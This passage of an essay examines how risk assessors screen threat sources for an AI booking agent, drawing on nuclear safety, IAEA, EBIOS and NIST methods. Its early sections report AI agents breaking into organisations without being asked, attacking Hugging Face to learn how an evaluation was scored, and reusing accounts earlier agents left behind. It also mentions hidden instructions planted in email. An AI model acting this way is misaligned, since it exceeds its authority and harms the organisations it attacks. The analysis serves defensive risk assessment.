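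But MATRA's hostile sources have to pass the intent test. To keep the agent in the assessment, the assessor would need to name a credible motive in advance, and hardly anyone would have written that an AI might attack Hugging Face to find out how its evaluation was scored.

A separate class for AI agents would avoid the question of motive. The assessor would include any outside agent that has a path to the system, then rate how capable such agents are, how often they act outside their assigned task and whether they persist when blocked. This is consistent with AISI's expectation of harm from capable agents that exceed their authority, as well as from people who misuse models.

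This also has drawbacks. One more source adds 21 combinations to the booking assessment, and the class needs a boundary. If a criminal tells an agent to steal records, the criminal is the source and the agent is a tool. If hidden text takes over an agent, the source is whoever wrote the text. Sun and Zhang's benchmark covers both cases, since it sorts risks into harmless requests, malicious users and injected instructions, but none of these categories clearly fits the Medicare agent. The benchmark's harmless requests are dangerous because of the setting in which the agent carries them out, whereas the Medicare agent broke into a server without being asked to.

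The label also affects how much evidence assessors get. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it used to treat misalignment, meaning AI behaviour its developers didn't intend, largely as a research question and report it in research publications. After the Hugging Face attack it followed the procedure for a security incident, which includes telling the victim. An organisation that learns of a break-in only from a research paper, or never learns of it, can't use it as evidence in this year's assessment.

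For other people's agents, the separate class seems the best of the three, mainly because the assessor doesn't have to guess at aims or treat a determined search for a way in as a mistake. For the developer's own agent, the accidental source still works well for mistakes like IS8, but the assessor should add the separate class if the agent can work for a long time without supervision.

### Evidence about an AI system's aims

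An assessor might still want to exclude an AI system on the grounds that it has no harmful aims. Anthropic's report offers about the best support for such a claim that any developer has published. Anthropic reports no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in any of the runs it describes. The models were doing the exercise, and the prompt had wrongly told them they had no internet access, so they generally mistook the real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

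Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026. Only the newest model stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison. It was also judging its own models, and was still discussing an independent review with METR.

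Even if the judgement that the models had no harmful aims is correct, it doesn't justify excluding them from a risk assessment, because they still broke into three organisations. An assessor needs to know how an agent behaves when it can't finish its task by permitted means.

Developers could measure that by counting. If a tester sees no unsanctioned actions in n independent runs, the highest rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is given by

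(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs come to about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. AISI's figure also includes failed attempts, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and in internet access, so a rate measured under one set of conditions is a poor guide to the rate under another.

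The formula also assumes that the runs don't affect each other. Among 533 OpenAI agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A model with an excellent record when working alone could therefore still behave badly alongside other agents.

Wijk and colleagues identified the interest in the scorer by reading what the models wrote while working, which gives some evidence of why the models acted. But they had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. AISI had fewer runs to study and still can't say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The METR investigation also didn't cover whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have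 done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Excluding these agents for lack of harmful aims would require answers to all three questions.

The booking developer knows which model runs the agent on the workstation and can read what Anthropic publishes about it. Hugging Face couldn't do the same, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't released. Even Wijk and colleagues, working at OpenAI's offices, couldn't question it. An assessor can't vouch for the aims of a model that nobody outside its developer has heard of, so the only sound reason to exclude other people's agents is that they have no path to the system.

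## What an exclusion does to the risk score

Wrongly excluding a threat source can leave the risk score unchanged or hide most of the remaining risk, depending on which other sources the assessment includes and which defences are already in place.

### Zero and low

Dropping a source-scenario pair has the same effect on the score as setting its likelihood to zero. A High-impact scenario with a Low likelihood rating still scores 3, but it gets no score if all its sources are excluded.

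Engineers who estimate rare natural hazards avoid zero even for events that nobody has seen. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards*, estimate how often a solar flare stronger than any on record would reach the Earth. Four centuries of sunspot records show no sign of one, and their formula adds half an event to that count:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ 400 years = 0.00125 a year, or one in 800 years

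If a developer's logs show no attack by a competitor in two years, the same formula gives 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 attacks per year, or one every four years. That is probably far too high for a small platform, because the formula uses no other information about competitors. But two years without an attack is too short a record to justify an estimate of zero.

### The highest source or the total

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to combine its ratings. One way is to base the scenario's score on the highest-rated source. Dropping a source then changes the score only if that source would have been rated higher than all the others.

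The other way is to add up expected losses:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Here p₁ is the chance that the first source causes the loss within a year, and L₁ is the size of that loss. Dropping any source whose chance of causing a loss is above zero makes this total too low.

In an invented example, a theft of the customer records costs the developer $400,000 whoever commits it. The developer then adds controls that work well against the customer and the competitor but hardly slow down a criminal group:

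| Source | Chance per year before controls | Expected loss | Chance per year after controls | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 5% | $20,000 | 0.1% | $400 |
| Competitor | 2% | $8,000 | 0.2% | $800 |
| Criminal group | 1% | $4,000 | 0.8% | $3,200 |
| Total | | $32,000 | | $4,400 |

An assessor who left out the criminal group would miss an eighth of the expected loss before the controls and nearly three quarters of it afterwards. The controls would appear to cut the loss by 96%, from $28,000 to $1,200, but the true reduction is 86%. Under the highest-source rule, the exclusion makes no difference before the controls because the customer is the most likely thief. After the controls, the most likely thief is the group, which the assessment leaves out.

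Assessors can add dollars in this way but not MATRA's scores, which only rank risks. Three pairs that each score 3 don't amount to one Very High risk of 9. Adding expected losses can also overstate the total, because it counts the full $400,000 for every theft, and a second theft of the same records might do little extra damage.

Van hamme and colleagues recommend assessing risk from two perspectives. The weakest-link view covers only the single easiest path, while the full-attack-surface view covers all feasible paths together, in case several moderate ones add up. The second view comes closer to the total risk, but it includes only the paths of sources still in the assessment, so it can't make up for a false exclusion.

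### Putting a skilled source back

MATRA's matrices show the same effect. Suppose the developer has closed every way of getting the customer records out except one that involves breaking out of the sandbox. This vector needs High skill, and its residual success likelihood is Moderate. The rating for making the agent obey is still High, and so is the impact.

| Source | Capability | Capability fit | Likelihood of getting the records out | Likelihood of the scenario | Risk |
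|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Competitor | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High (6) |
| Skilled criminal group | High | High | High | High | Very High (9) |

If the customer is the only source in the assessment, the developer sees a score of 3 and may reasonably stop there. Putting the criminal group back raises the score to 9, although the system has not changed.

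Without any protections, the customer in the same scenario already scores 9, the highest possible score, so putting the group back changes nothing. An assessor who checked the exclusion at this stage would conclude that it was harmless. A false exclusion can therefore stay hidden until the developer adds controls, which is also when they start to rely on the lower score.

The matrices make this worse for any source with High capability. Such a source always has a High fit, which keeps its likelihood at Moderate or above even when the residual likelihood is Low. With High impact, the score can't fall below 6. The email allow-list and output sanitisation that bring the customer's score down to 3 would leave a High-capability source at 6 or more.

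An excluded source may also have a vector that isn't in the tree. The maker of a malicious plugin might read the database password from the workspace and copy the records directly. Neither the allow-list nor output sanitisation would stop that, because the records never pass through an email or a reply. Rescoring the existing tree with a different capability would miss this route.

One argument against putting every skilled source back is that good controls would then do little to lower the scores. Eight of the nine scenarios in the case study have High impact, and if the assessment included a nation-state, all eight would score at least 6 whatever the developer did.

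The problem arises because MATRA uses intent only to filter sources. In effect, it treats the chance of an attack as zero for a dropped source and as certain for a kept one. For accidents, MATRA caps the likelihood of the result at the inherent likelihood of the mistake, and an assessor could apply a similar cap to attacks. If the assessor rated the chance of an attack by the state as Low, the state would score 3 and stay in the assessment without making the controls look useless.

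### Twenty small exclusions

Each exclusion may look safe when the assessor considers it alone. Suppose an assessor drops 20 sources, each with a 1% chance of acting in the coming year, and they act independently. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the yearly chances stay the same, the chance of an attack by at least one of the 20 sources over three years is about 45%, even though the assessor would have been right about most of them.

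A threat source that acts may still fail. If one attack in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 2%.

The 20 sources are probably not independent, because a published attack tool could prompt several of them to act in the same year. The chance that at least one acts in a given year could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if they all act together or not at all, to 20%, if no two ever act in the same year. When sources tend to act together, more years pass without an attack, but one year may bring several. NIST warns that the overall harm can then exceed what an assessor estimated for each risk separately, and may be more than the organisation can bear.

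The case study's selection removed 63 source-scenario pairs, but these involve only seven sources. A criminal group that ignores the booking platform probably does so in all nine scenarios, so counting the 63 pairs as independent would exaggerate the danger.

### When a source is worth keeping

Keeping a source in the assessment costs money, and so does any control that results. Call this cost C. If the control prevents a loss of L, and the source would otherwise cause that loss with probability p, then keeping the source saves p × L on average. It is worth the cost if p × L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is

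p* = C ÷ L

Suppose, using invented figures, that analysing a source and adding a control for it would cost $2,000 and prevent a loss of $400,000. The break-even probability is 2,000 ÷ 400,000, or 0.5%, so the developer should keep the source in the assessment if its chance of causing the loss is higher than that.

The calculation makes several assumptions, and changing them moves the threshold:

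| Assumption | If it's wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The control always works | It stops only half the attacks, so it avoids $200,000 on average | 1% |
| The control lasts one year | It lasts four years, so it costs $500 a year | 0.125% |
| The developer cares only about the average cost | A loss of $400,000 would end the business | Below 0.5% |
| The control helps against this source only | It also stops other sources | Below 0.5% |

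The last assumption matters most when the assessor judges pairs one at a time. Suppose the $2,000 covers $500 of analysis and a $1,500 control, and that 20 sources each have a 0.4% chance of causing the loss. Each source has an expected loss of $1,600, which is less than $2,000, so the assessor excludes all 20. But if one control would stop all of them, analysing every source and buying the control would cost $11,500, which is less than the combined expected loss of $32,000.

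The formula also shows why assessors exclude anything. At $500 each, analysing all 210 combinations of source, asset and harm would cost $105,000, which few solo developers could afford to spend on a booking service.

Hardly anyone can tell a 0.4% chance of attack from a 0.6% chance. Where historical data is scarce, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. An assessor could apply the break-even test to these bands and drop a source only if its whole band lies below 0.5%, for example from 0.01% to 0.1%. A source with a band from 0.1% to 1% would stay in the assessment.

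### Numerical screening in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers also drop hazards from their assessments, and they have numerical rules for it. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they estimate how often chains of failures would damage the reactor core. They include outside hazards such as floods and meteorites unless a hazard meets a criterion for leaving it out. Fiely and colleagues, who work for the reactor company Westinghouse, describe two numerical criteria, either of which is enough:

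| Criterion | Older US plants | Newer plants with a very low baseline risk |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage due to the hazard | Less than once in a million years | Less than once in 100 million years |
| Frequency of the hazard, if it has less than a 10% chance of damaging the core | Less than once in 100,000 years | Less than once in 10 million years |

The criteria for older plants are meant to keep each dropped hazard to about 1% of the plant's total risk. The stricter figures for newer plants follow from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020), under which, as Fiely and colleagues explain, engineers should adjust the threshold to the plant's baseline risk. A hazard that added 1% to the risk of an older plant could double the risk of a plant 100 times safer.

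The same problem arose with the criminal group in the booking example, whose share of the expected loss grew when the developer reduced the rest. Before the controls, the 1% rule would let an assessor leave out a source in that example if its expected loss was under $320 a year. After the controls, the limit would be $44.

A threshold applied to each hazard separately doesn't limit the total risk from the hazards below it. Ten hazards at just under 1% each could add nearly 10% to the baseline. Fiely and colleagues, for example, divide meteorites into 17 size bands and estimate how often each would strike close enough to damage a plant. If every such strike damaged the core, 16 of the 17 bands would be below the threshold of one in 100 million years, but together those 16 would come to about three and a half times the threshold. The engineers therefore compare the total for all meteorites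 with the threshold, and that total is too high for them to exclude meteorites.

An assessor of an AI agent could make the same mistake by dividing sources too finely. Criminal groups as a category might have a 2% chance of attacking the booking platform. If the assessor lists 40 groups separately, each has a chance of about 0.05%, and all 40 fall below the break-even probability. The assessor should apply the test to the whole category before splitting it.

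Fiely and colleagues object that the stricter thresholds require a lot of work on meteorites and solar flares without making the public measurably safer. They also propose measuring a hazard against the plant's risk from all hazards, which would roughly double the limit for their example plant. Their employer would benefit from easier screening, but the objection has some merit. In the booking example, a source with an expected loss of $200 a year would be above the $44 limit, but spending $2,000 on it would be a waste. For a small business, the break-even test is a better basis for dropping a source than its share of the remaining risk, provided the assessor repeats the test after adding controls.

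A threshold is also useful only for hazards that somebody has listed. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) asks engineers to look for possible accidents "without preconceptions or reliance on predefined lists". MATRA relies on a predefined list that leaves out other organisations' AI agents.

These numerical rules suit hazards that don't react to the plant's defences. For saboteurs, the IAEA's nuclear security guidance uses an assessment of adversaries instead.

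### Attackers who respond to defences

Threat shifting makes a human attacker different from a meteorite. NIST describes four things that an attacker may change after noticing a defence:

| What changes | Example in the booking case |
|---|---|
| Timing | A competitor waits until the developer is on holiday |
| Target | A criminal group gives up on a well-protected platform and picks the booking service |
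| Resources | An angry customer pays somebody who can break out of a sandbox |
| Method | A competitor hides its instructions in a web page instead of an email |

NIST adds that sophisticated attackers tend to take the path of least resistance and that their responses aren't always predictable. The benefit they expect also affects whether and when they shift.

Each of these changes can make a rating or an exclusion wrong. When the customer hires help, the source's capability rises from Low to High, and the score in the sandbox example rises from 3 to 9. The criminal group may change its target because another company installed a new firewall, which the booking developer cannot know about.

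Defences can also make a dropped pair plausible. Suppose an assessor drops the competitor as a source of false material planted in the agent's memory (IS4), because emailing a hidden instruction is an easier way to get the customer list. If the developer then blocks hidden instructions in email, that reason no longer holds, and planting false material may become the competitor's best option.

### Cox's criticism

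Assessors often calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying three numbers:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the chance that somebody attacks), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm that follows). In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argues that methods based on this formula can fail to guide defenders to the best use of their resources. The US government was using such methods to protect infrastructure from terrorists.

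Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which a defender sets the chance of one attack to zero. A terrorist can carry out attack A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, the defender predicts that the terrorist will choose B, assigns A a probability of zero and spends everything on B.

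But the terrorist may be able to find out more before choosing. If research reveals whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't, and the terrorist will switch to A. The best defence depends on what the terrorist can learn, as the expected deaths under Brown and Cox's assumptions show:

| What the terrorist can learn beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender partly protects both |
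|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work, choosing A if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Setting A to zero is harmless in the first row but harmful in the other two. Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the range of things an attacker might know and choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means partly protecting both targets. However, that defence doubles the expected deaths if the terrorist can't learn anything.

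An attacker interested in the booking agent can learn a lot with little effort. For example, a competitor can send a dozen harmless messages to the support address and see which hidden instructions the agent follows before choosing a target. The lower rows therefore fit this case better than the first.

Past data can also mislead a defender about which attacks to worry about. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of attacks by two kinds of attacker:

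| Attackers | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B. A looks more dangerous only because the skilled attackers have mostly used it, so a defender who sees only the first row would strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push the skilled attackers towards B, their success rate will go up. MATRA is less prone to this mistake than a method with a single "attacker" because it keeps sources with different capabilities separate, but excluding the skilled ones removes that advantage.

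The three numbers can also depend on each other. Suppose an attack on the agent has a 90% chance of success on one day in ten, just after a faulty update, and a 10% chance on other days. The average is 18%, but an attacker who waits for a faulty update has a 90% chance. An assessor who rates residual success likelihood from the average would greatly underestimate that attacker's chance of success.

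The assessment may influence what attackers do. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the middle one. If an attacker got hold of the booking developer's assessment, the missing sources and routes would show what the developer hadn't examined.

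### What coarse ratings can still do

Cox, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence with those responses in mind. A solo developer is unlikely to build a mathematical model of this, but they can ask the simpler question of what each source would try next if a new control blocked its current route.

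Ezell defends the older methods in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment can be useful for studying terrorism despite its limitations and proposing to test it alongside other approaches. Brown and Cox quote an earlier version of this argument, in which expected consequences are only "a useful first-order indicator" of risk. Brown and Cox's counterexamples show that the formula for expected consequences can lead to bad recommendations, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

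MATRA avoids some of the criticism because assessors don't have to guess a small probability of attack. They score each source they keep as if it would attack. This is fairly close to what Brown and Cox want, since they favour preparing for what adversaries can do over guessing what they will do. The criticism applies much more strongly to the sources assessors drop, because dropping a source means predicting with complete confidence that it will choose not to attack.

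Coarse ratings can also be good enough for deciding what to fix first. NIST says that on a 100-point scale, the difference between 70 and 71 is relatively insignificant, while that between 36 and 70 is relatively significant. The booking developer can tell from the ratings that a sandbox alone won't protect the customer records, without knowing whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1% or 5%. The ranking is less reliable evidence that a score of 3 is low enough to stop making fixes, because that depends on which threat sources the assessment leaves out.

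## Justifying, recording and reopening an exclusion

MATRA has no step for recording which threat sources assessors left out and why. Some other methods have one, and they also differ from MATRA in which reasons are sufficient to exclude a source and in what happens to the source afterward.

### Screening adversaries in nuclear security

The most explicit procedure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide for governments, explains how to write a design basis threat, which describes the adversaries that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. The government collects what it knows about everyone who might attack, and then screens them:

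1. Identify the targets where an attack could have radiological consequences that the government regards as unacceptable.
2. Drop an adversary who lacks the capability to cause such consequences, without counting the site's existing defences.
3. Review the motivation and intention of the remaining adversaries, and drop one only if it has neither.
4. Document the reason for each exclusion.
5. Consider the adversary again if new information affects that reason.

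Ignoring existing defences is a deliberate precaution. If a government left an adversary off its list because a fence would stop it, the site's operator could later see no reason for the fence and take it down. Similarly, an assessor of the booking agent might leave out strangers who scan the internet because OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections. A year later, the developer might want to reach the agent from a phone, see no such strangers in the assessment, and open the gateway.

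The IAEA also urges caution about excluding a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive. It says the government should ask whether the supposed motive fits the consequences of an attack, and whether the government's information is good enough to rely on. In the booking case, an assessor who wanted to exclude a skilled criminal group as a threat source for the theft of customer records (IS6) would have to explain why a group that steals for money wouldn't want records it could sell.

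The IAEA treats poor information as a reason for more analysis. Design basis threats take a lot of work, so governments write them mainly for the most dangerous sites and materials. But the IAEA advises considering one for less dangerous sites too if a highly capable adversary's intentions are unknown or there is too little data. Under MATRA, by contrast, an assessor who knows nothing about a threat source's intent could easily conclude that it has no credible intent.

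### Motivation without intention

The IAEA treats motivation and intention as two different things. Motivation is why someone would attack, such as money, ideology or a grudge. Intention is what they mean to do, such as sabotage or theft. MATRA asks for "credible motivation" when the assessor selects sources for the whole deployment, and for "credible intent" when the assessor considers a single scenario. Taken literally, these rules treat a capable source with a path to the system as follows:

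| What the assessor finds | IAEA | MATRA, whole deployment | MATRA, single scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive and intention | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Motive, but no intention | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Intention, but no motive | Keep | Drop | Keep, if it gets this far |
| Neither | May drop, with caution | Drop | Drop |

A competitor that would gain from an outage has a motive, even if it has shown no intention of causing one. A stranger who threatens to take the platform down without saying why has an intention but no known motive. The IAEA's rule keeps both threat sources in the assessment. Van hamme and colleagues may have meant the same thing by their two terms, but an assessor can only go by the wording.

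The IAEA's wording isn't fully consistent either. The screening ends with a list of capable adversaries who "might have the motivation and the intention" to attack. A strict reader could take this to require both, although "might" suggests that they only have to be possible.

Under the IAEA's approach, a government describes each adversary's likely modes of access alongside characteristics such as funding, tools and the ability to exploit insiders. There is no separate test for a path to the target. The government can also draw on intelligence agencies, which are supposed to say how much confidence their information deserves. A solo developer has no such help and will more often have to write "unknown".

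### Pairs that stay on a secondary list

*EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), from France's national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has assessors rank threats rather than simply include or exclude them. Assessors pair attackers with their goals, listing as many pairs as they can. They then usually rate each pair by the attacker's motivation, its resources and whether it is active in the organisation's sector or a similar one. Three to six pairs are generally enough to take forward. The rest become secondary pairs, which assessors monitor if possible and may study later.

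ANSSI advises teams to write down why they gave each rating, so that they can reassess it more easily in the next cycle. Its example is an invented vaccine manufacturer:

| Attacker and objective | Written reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Activist wants to sabotage the national vaccination campaign | Anti-vaccine groups are more active in the media now that the flu campaign has resumed | Kept |
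| Competitor wants to steal research | The company has just announced that its work on a hotly contested vaccine is almost finished | Kept |
| Activist wants to publish material about animal tests | Activists broke into slaughterhouses to film twice in the past year, but never into a laboratory | Set aside for now |
| Criminal threatens to alter vaccines unless the company pays | Ransomware attacks are increasing, but few confirmed cases involve industrial systems | Set aside for now |

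A similar example in the earlier English edition, ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), has only plus signs for each criterion. The written reasons are much more useful because a colleague can check them, which isn't possible with plus signs. For example, a colleague can check the reason about animal tests a year later by looking for break-ins at laboratories.

If a team knows too little about an attacker's activity, it can rate the pair on motivation and resources alone. ANSSI's *Identifier et caracteriser les sources de risque*, a supplement to the method, suggests this matrix:

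| Attacker's resources | Low motivation | Significant motivation | Strong motivation | Maximum motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Large | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

An attacker with the greatest resources never rates below Medium, even if it seems to have little interest in the target. This has much the same effect as the IAEA's warning about capable adversaries. The vaccine team kept the pairs it rated Medium, so a team that did the same would keep a nation-state that MATRA's case study leaves out.

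The matrix works less well for attackers with few resources. A customer in this group rates Low even with significant motivation, although the malicious customer is the most realistic hostile source in MATRA's case study. An assessor of an AI agent should therefore compare the attacker's resources with what the attack needs.

ANSSI deals with innocent suppliers better by having the team rate how dangerous each supplier or partner is as a route for somebody else's attack. ANSSI stresses that a high rating implies no malice. The rating depends on how much the organisation relies on the supplier, how far the supplier's access reaches, how mature its security is and how much the organisation trusts it. The maker of the booking agent's email plugin would probably rate high for access, because the plugin handles all the support email.

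Setting a pair aside is also less risky under EBIOS than under MATRA, because the team checks the system against a baseline of standard security measures before choosing any pairs. These measures are meant to cover accidents and common attacks, and they still apply to pairs the team never studies.

Organisations that follow NIST rate how relevant each threat event is, and those that accept more risk are more likely to demand substantive evidence before they take an event seriously. Two assessors with the same facts can therefore reach different decisions, and if they record only "not relevant", a reader can't tell whether the decision was based on the facts or on the organisation's appetite for risk. If an event is relevant but the assessor finds no weakness it could exploit, they can move it to the end of the table or to a separate one so that the next assessor can reconsider it.

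### Four reasons for leaving a source out

These methods allow assessors to leave out a source for four different reasons, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

| Reason | What the assessor claims | Useful evidence | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent | The source doesn't want this harm or anything that the harm would help it get | Its interests, its past conduct, what it would lose | A dispute, a change of owner, a cheaper attack |
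| No path | Nothing the source writes or controls can reach the system | The list of what the agent reads, installs, remembers and obeys | A new tool or plugin |
| Too little skill | The source can't carry out any attack that would cause this harm | The easiest vector in the attack tree | A published exploit or a tool for hire |
| Too costly, or someone else's job | The source may attack, but the organisation won't prepare for it | The cost of protection, or an agreement with whoever is responsible | Cheaper protection, or the other party withdrawing |

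An adversary's lack of skill protects a target less than it seems to. NIST doesn't expect adversaries to start an attack they know is beyond them, but someone who overestimates their own skill may try anyway and break something without getting what they came for. Adversaries can also pay for skill they lack, as criminals did when they rented a password stealer to attack OpenClaw users.

The first three reasons in the table are claims about the attacker or the system that evidence can disprove. An exclusion for cost or duty is a decision about what the organisation will do. *Obérisk*, an account of how the French technology company Thales runs EBIOS as a series of brainstorming sessions, keeps such decisions separate from judgements of relevance. Teams reject a risk if they consider it irrelevant, and usually have to justify this. They postpone a less important risk and enter it in a register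 so that nobody forgets it. They decide whether to accept risks at a later stage, when they choose how to treat those they have analysed.

MATRA's rule allows an assessor to leave out a source only for lack of intent or lack of a path to the target, not for cost. An assessor who leaves out a foreign intelligence service because they think a solo developer could never afford to keep it out may therefore write "no credible intent". One way to catch this is to ask whether the source would still be left out if protection against it were free; if not, the reason is cost.

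### When the reason is cost or someone else's duty

The IAEA explicitly allows a government, after the screening, to lower the capabilities it assumes an adversary has if protection would cost society too much for the benefit. The government also sets a level of capability above which the state, not the site's operator, has the main responsibility for responding. The design basis threat covers only adversaries below that level. Those above it are still as dangerous, but the operator knows that the state is mainly responsible for dealing with them.

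AI developers also say which attackers their security is not meant to stop. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against "non-state threat actors". A thief with the weights could run a copy of the model outside Anthropic's control.

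On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets this standard, to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

States have a path to AI companies and enough skill to use it, and a valuable model gives them an obvious motive. The reason for leaving them out is closer to the IAEA's threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of a later version of the policy, cites a report by the research organisation RAND as finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community.

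Publishing an exclusion lets outsiders see which attackers a claim of good security covers and when that changes. Anyone who compares the two versions of the standard can see that the May amendment made it easier to meet without making the weights harder to steal. But announcing that a threat is beyond a company's means doesn't oblige a government to take it on. In the IAEA's scheme, by contrast, the government both sets the limit and takes responsibility for threats beyond it.

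The booking developer's assessment could have a similar gap. The developer can reasonably leave attacks on the language model itself to Anthropic, since it can't inspect the model. But the 2025 standard is about theft of the weights and doesn't cover every insider, so an insider who tampered with the model might be missing from both assessments. Before excluding a threat as another party's responsibility, the developer should check that the other party has taken it on.

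Excluding a source because of cost also leaves its expected loss unchanged. The developer may be right not to spend $2,000 on a source with an expected loss of $1,600 a year, but writing "no intent" would drop that $1,600 from the total. If the assessor writes "accepted" instead, the figure stays, and the developer can add it to the other accepted losses and check whether the sum is still tolerable.

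Accepting a risk also requires someone with the authority to accept it. ANSSI has the team name this person at the start of the study, and wants management to attend at least the final step of choosing the pairs. In the booking case, the developer is the obvious choice, but nobody has asked the customers whether they accept the risk, and they would bear part of the loss if their records leaked.

### When to look again

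The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment every 12 to 18 months, using the same process that produced it. EBIOS has a longer cycle for the whole study and a shorter one for technical attack scenarios. For the security approval of an information system, ANSSI says these cycles usually last three years and one year. The choice of attackers is part of the longer cycle, on the assumption that attackers and their aims change slowly.

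That theory fits vaccine manufacturers better than it fits AI agents. In early 2026, OpenClaw's public registry of add-ons nearly quadrupled within weeks, while attackers were adding malicious code to it. Under a three-year review cycle, an assessor who had excluded add-on makers that January would not reconsider the decision until 2029.

Events are therefore a better guide than the calendar. The IAEA's triggers for an early review translate easily to the booking case:

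| IAEA trigger | Equivalent for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| An event anywhere that significantly changes the threat, even outside the nuclear sector | Criminals attack other companies' agents through a plugin |
| A change in law, policy or agreements that affects who is responsible for what | The model's provider narrows the list of attackers it protects against |
| A change at a facility that could bring new consequences | The agent gets permission to issue refunds |
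| A request from an authority, a technical organisation or the operator | A security researcher emails the developer about a flaw |

A review doesn't have to change the exclusion. The developer may read about the plugin attack, confirm that the booking agent doesn't use that plugin or anything like it, and keep the exclusion with a new date.

Some warnings leave no time for a review. The IAEA recommends agreeing in advance on raised threat levels, with extra measures for each. The booking developer could decide now that, after any credible report of attacks through support email, the agent will stop reading attachments until the developer has investigated.

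### A sample record

The case study leaves out partners without giving a reason. The table below is an example record that gives a possible reason for excluding one partner, an invented company that processes the platform's payments.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Pair | Payment partner and an outage of the booking platform (IS5) |
| Reason | No intent |
| Evidence | The partner earns a fee on every booking and would lose income in an outage. The contract runs until December 2027. There have been no disputes |
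| What this doesn't cover | An employee of the partner acting alone, or a criminal who takes over the partner's email account |
| Confidence | Moderate. The developer knows the contract but not the partner's plans |
| Score if the reason is wrong | Very High (9), the same as for the competitor, which stays in the assessment |
| What would reopen it | The partner buys or launches a booking platform, disputes its fees or ends the contract, or one of its emails contains hidden text |
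| Review date | 1 October 2027 |
| Decided by | The developer, on 1 October 2026 |

The record includes a line on what the exclusion doesn't cover so that no one applies it too broadly. The partner firm has no reason to cause an outage, but a criminal using the firm's email account might have one, so the developer has to judge that case separately.

The score assumes that the partner is as skilled as the competitor and that the developer has added no protections. Given that score, wrongly excluding the partner would do little damage to the assessment, because the competitor already gives the scenario the highest possible score and a time limit on database queries would work against either of them. If the developer later drops the competitor from this scenario, the entry will be wrong and the developer will need to reassess the partner.

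The same form is much harder to fill in for the pair made up of the email plugin's maker and the theft of access keys (IS1). The maker has a path, so the developer would need evidence that the maker lacks intent to exclude the pair. The developer may know only an account name and a number of downloads, and wouldn't know how well the maker protects that account. The evidence line would stay almost empty, which is a good reason to keep the pair.

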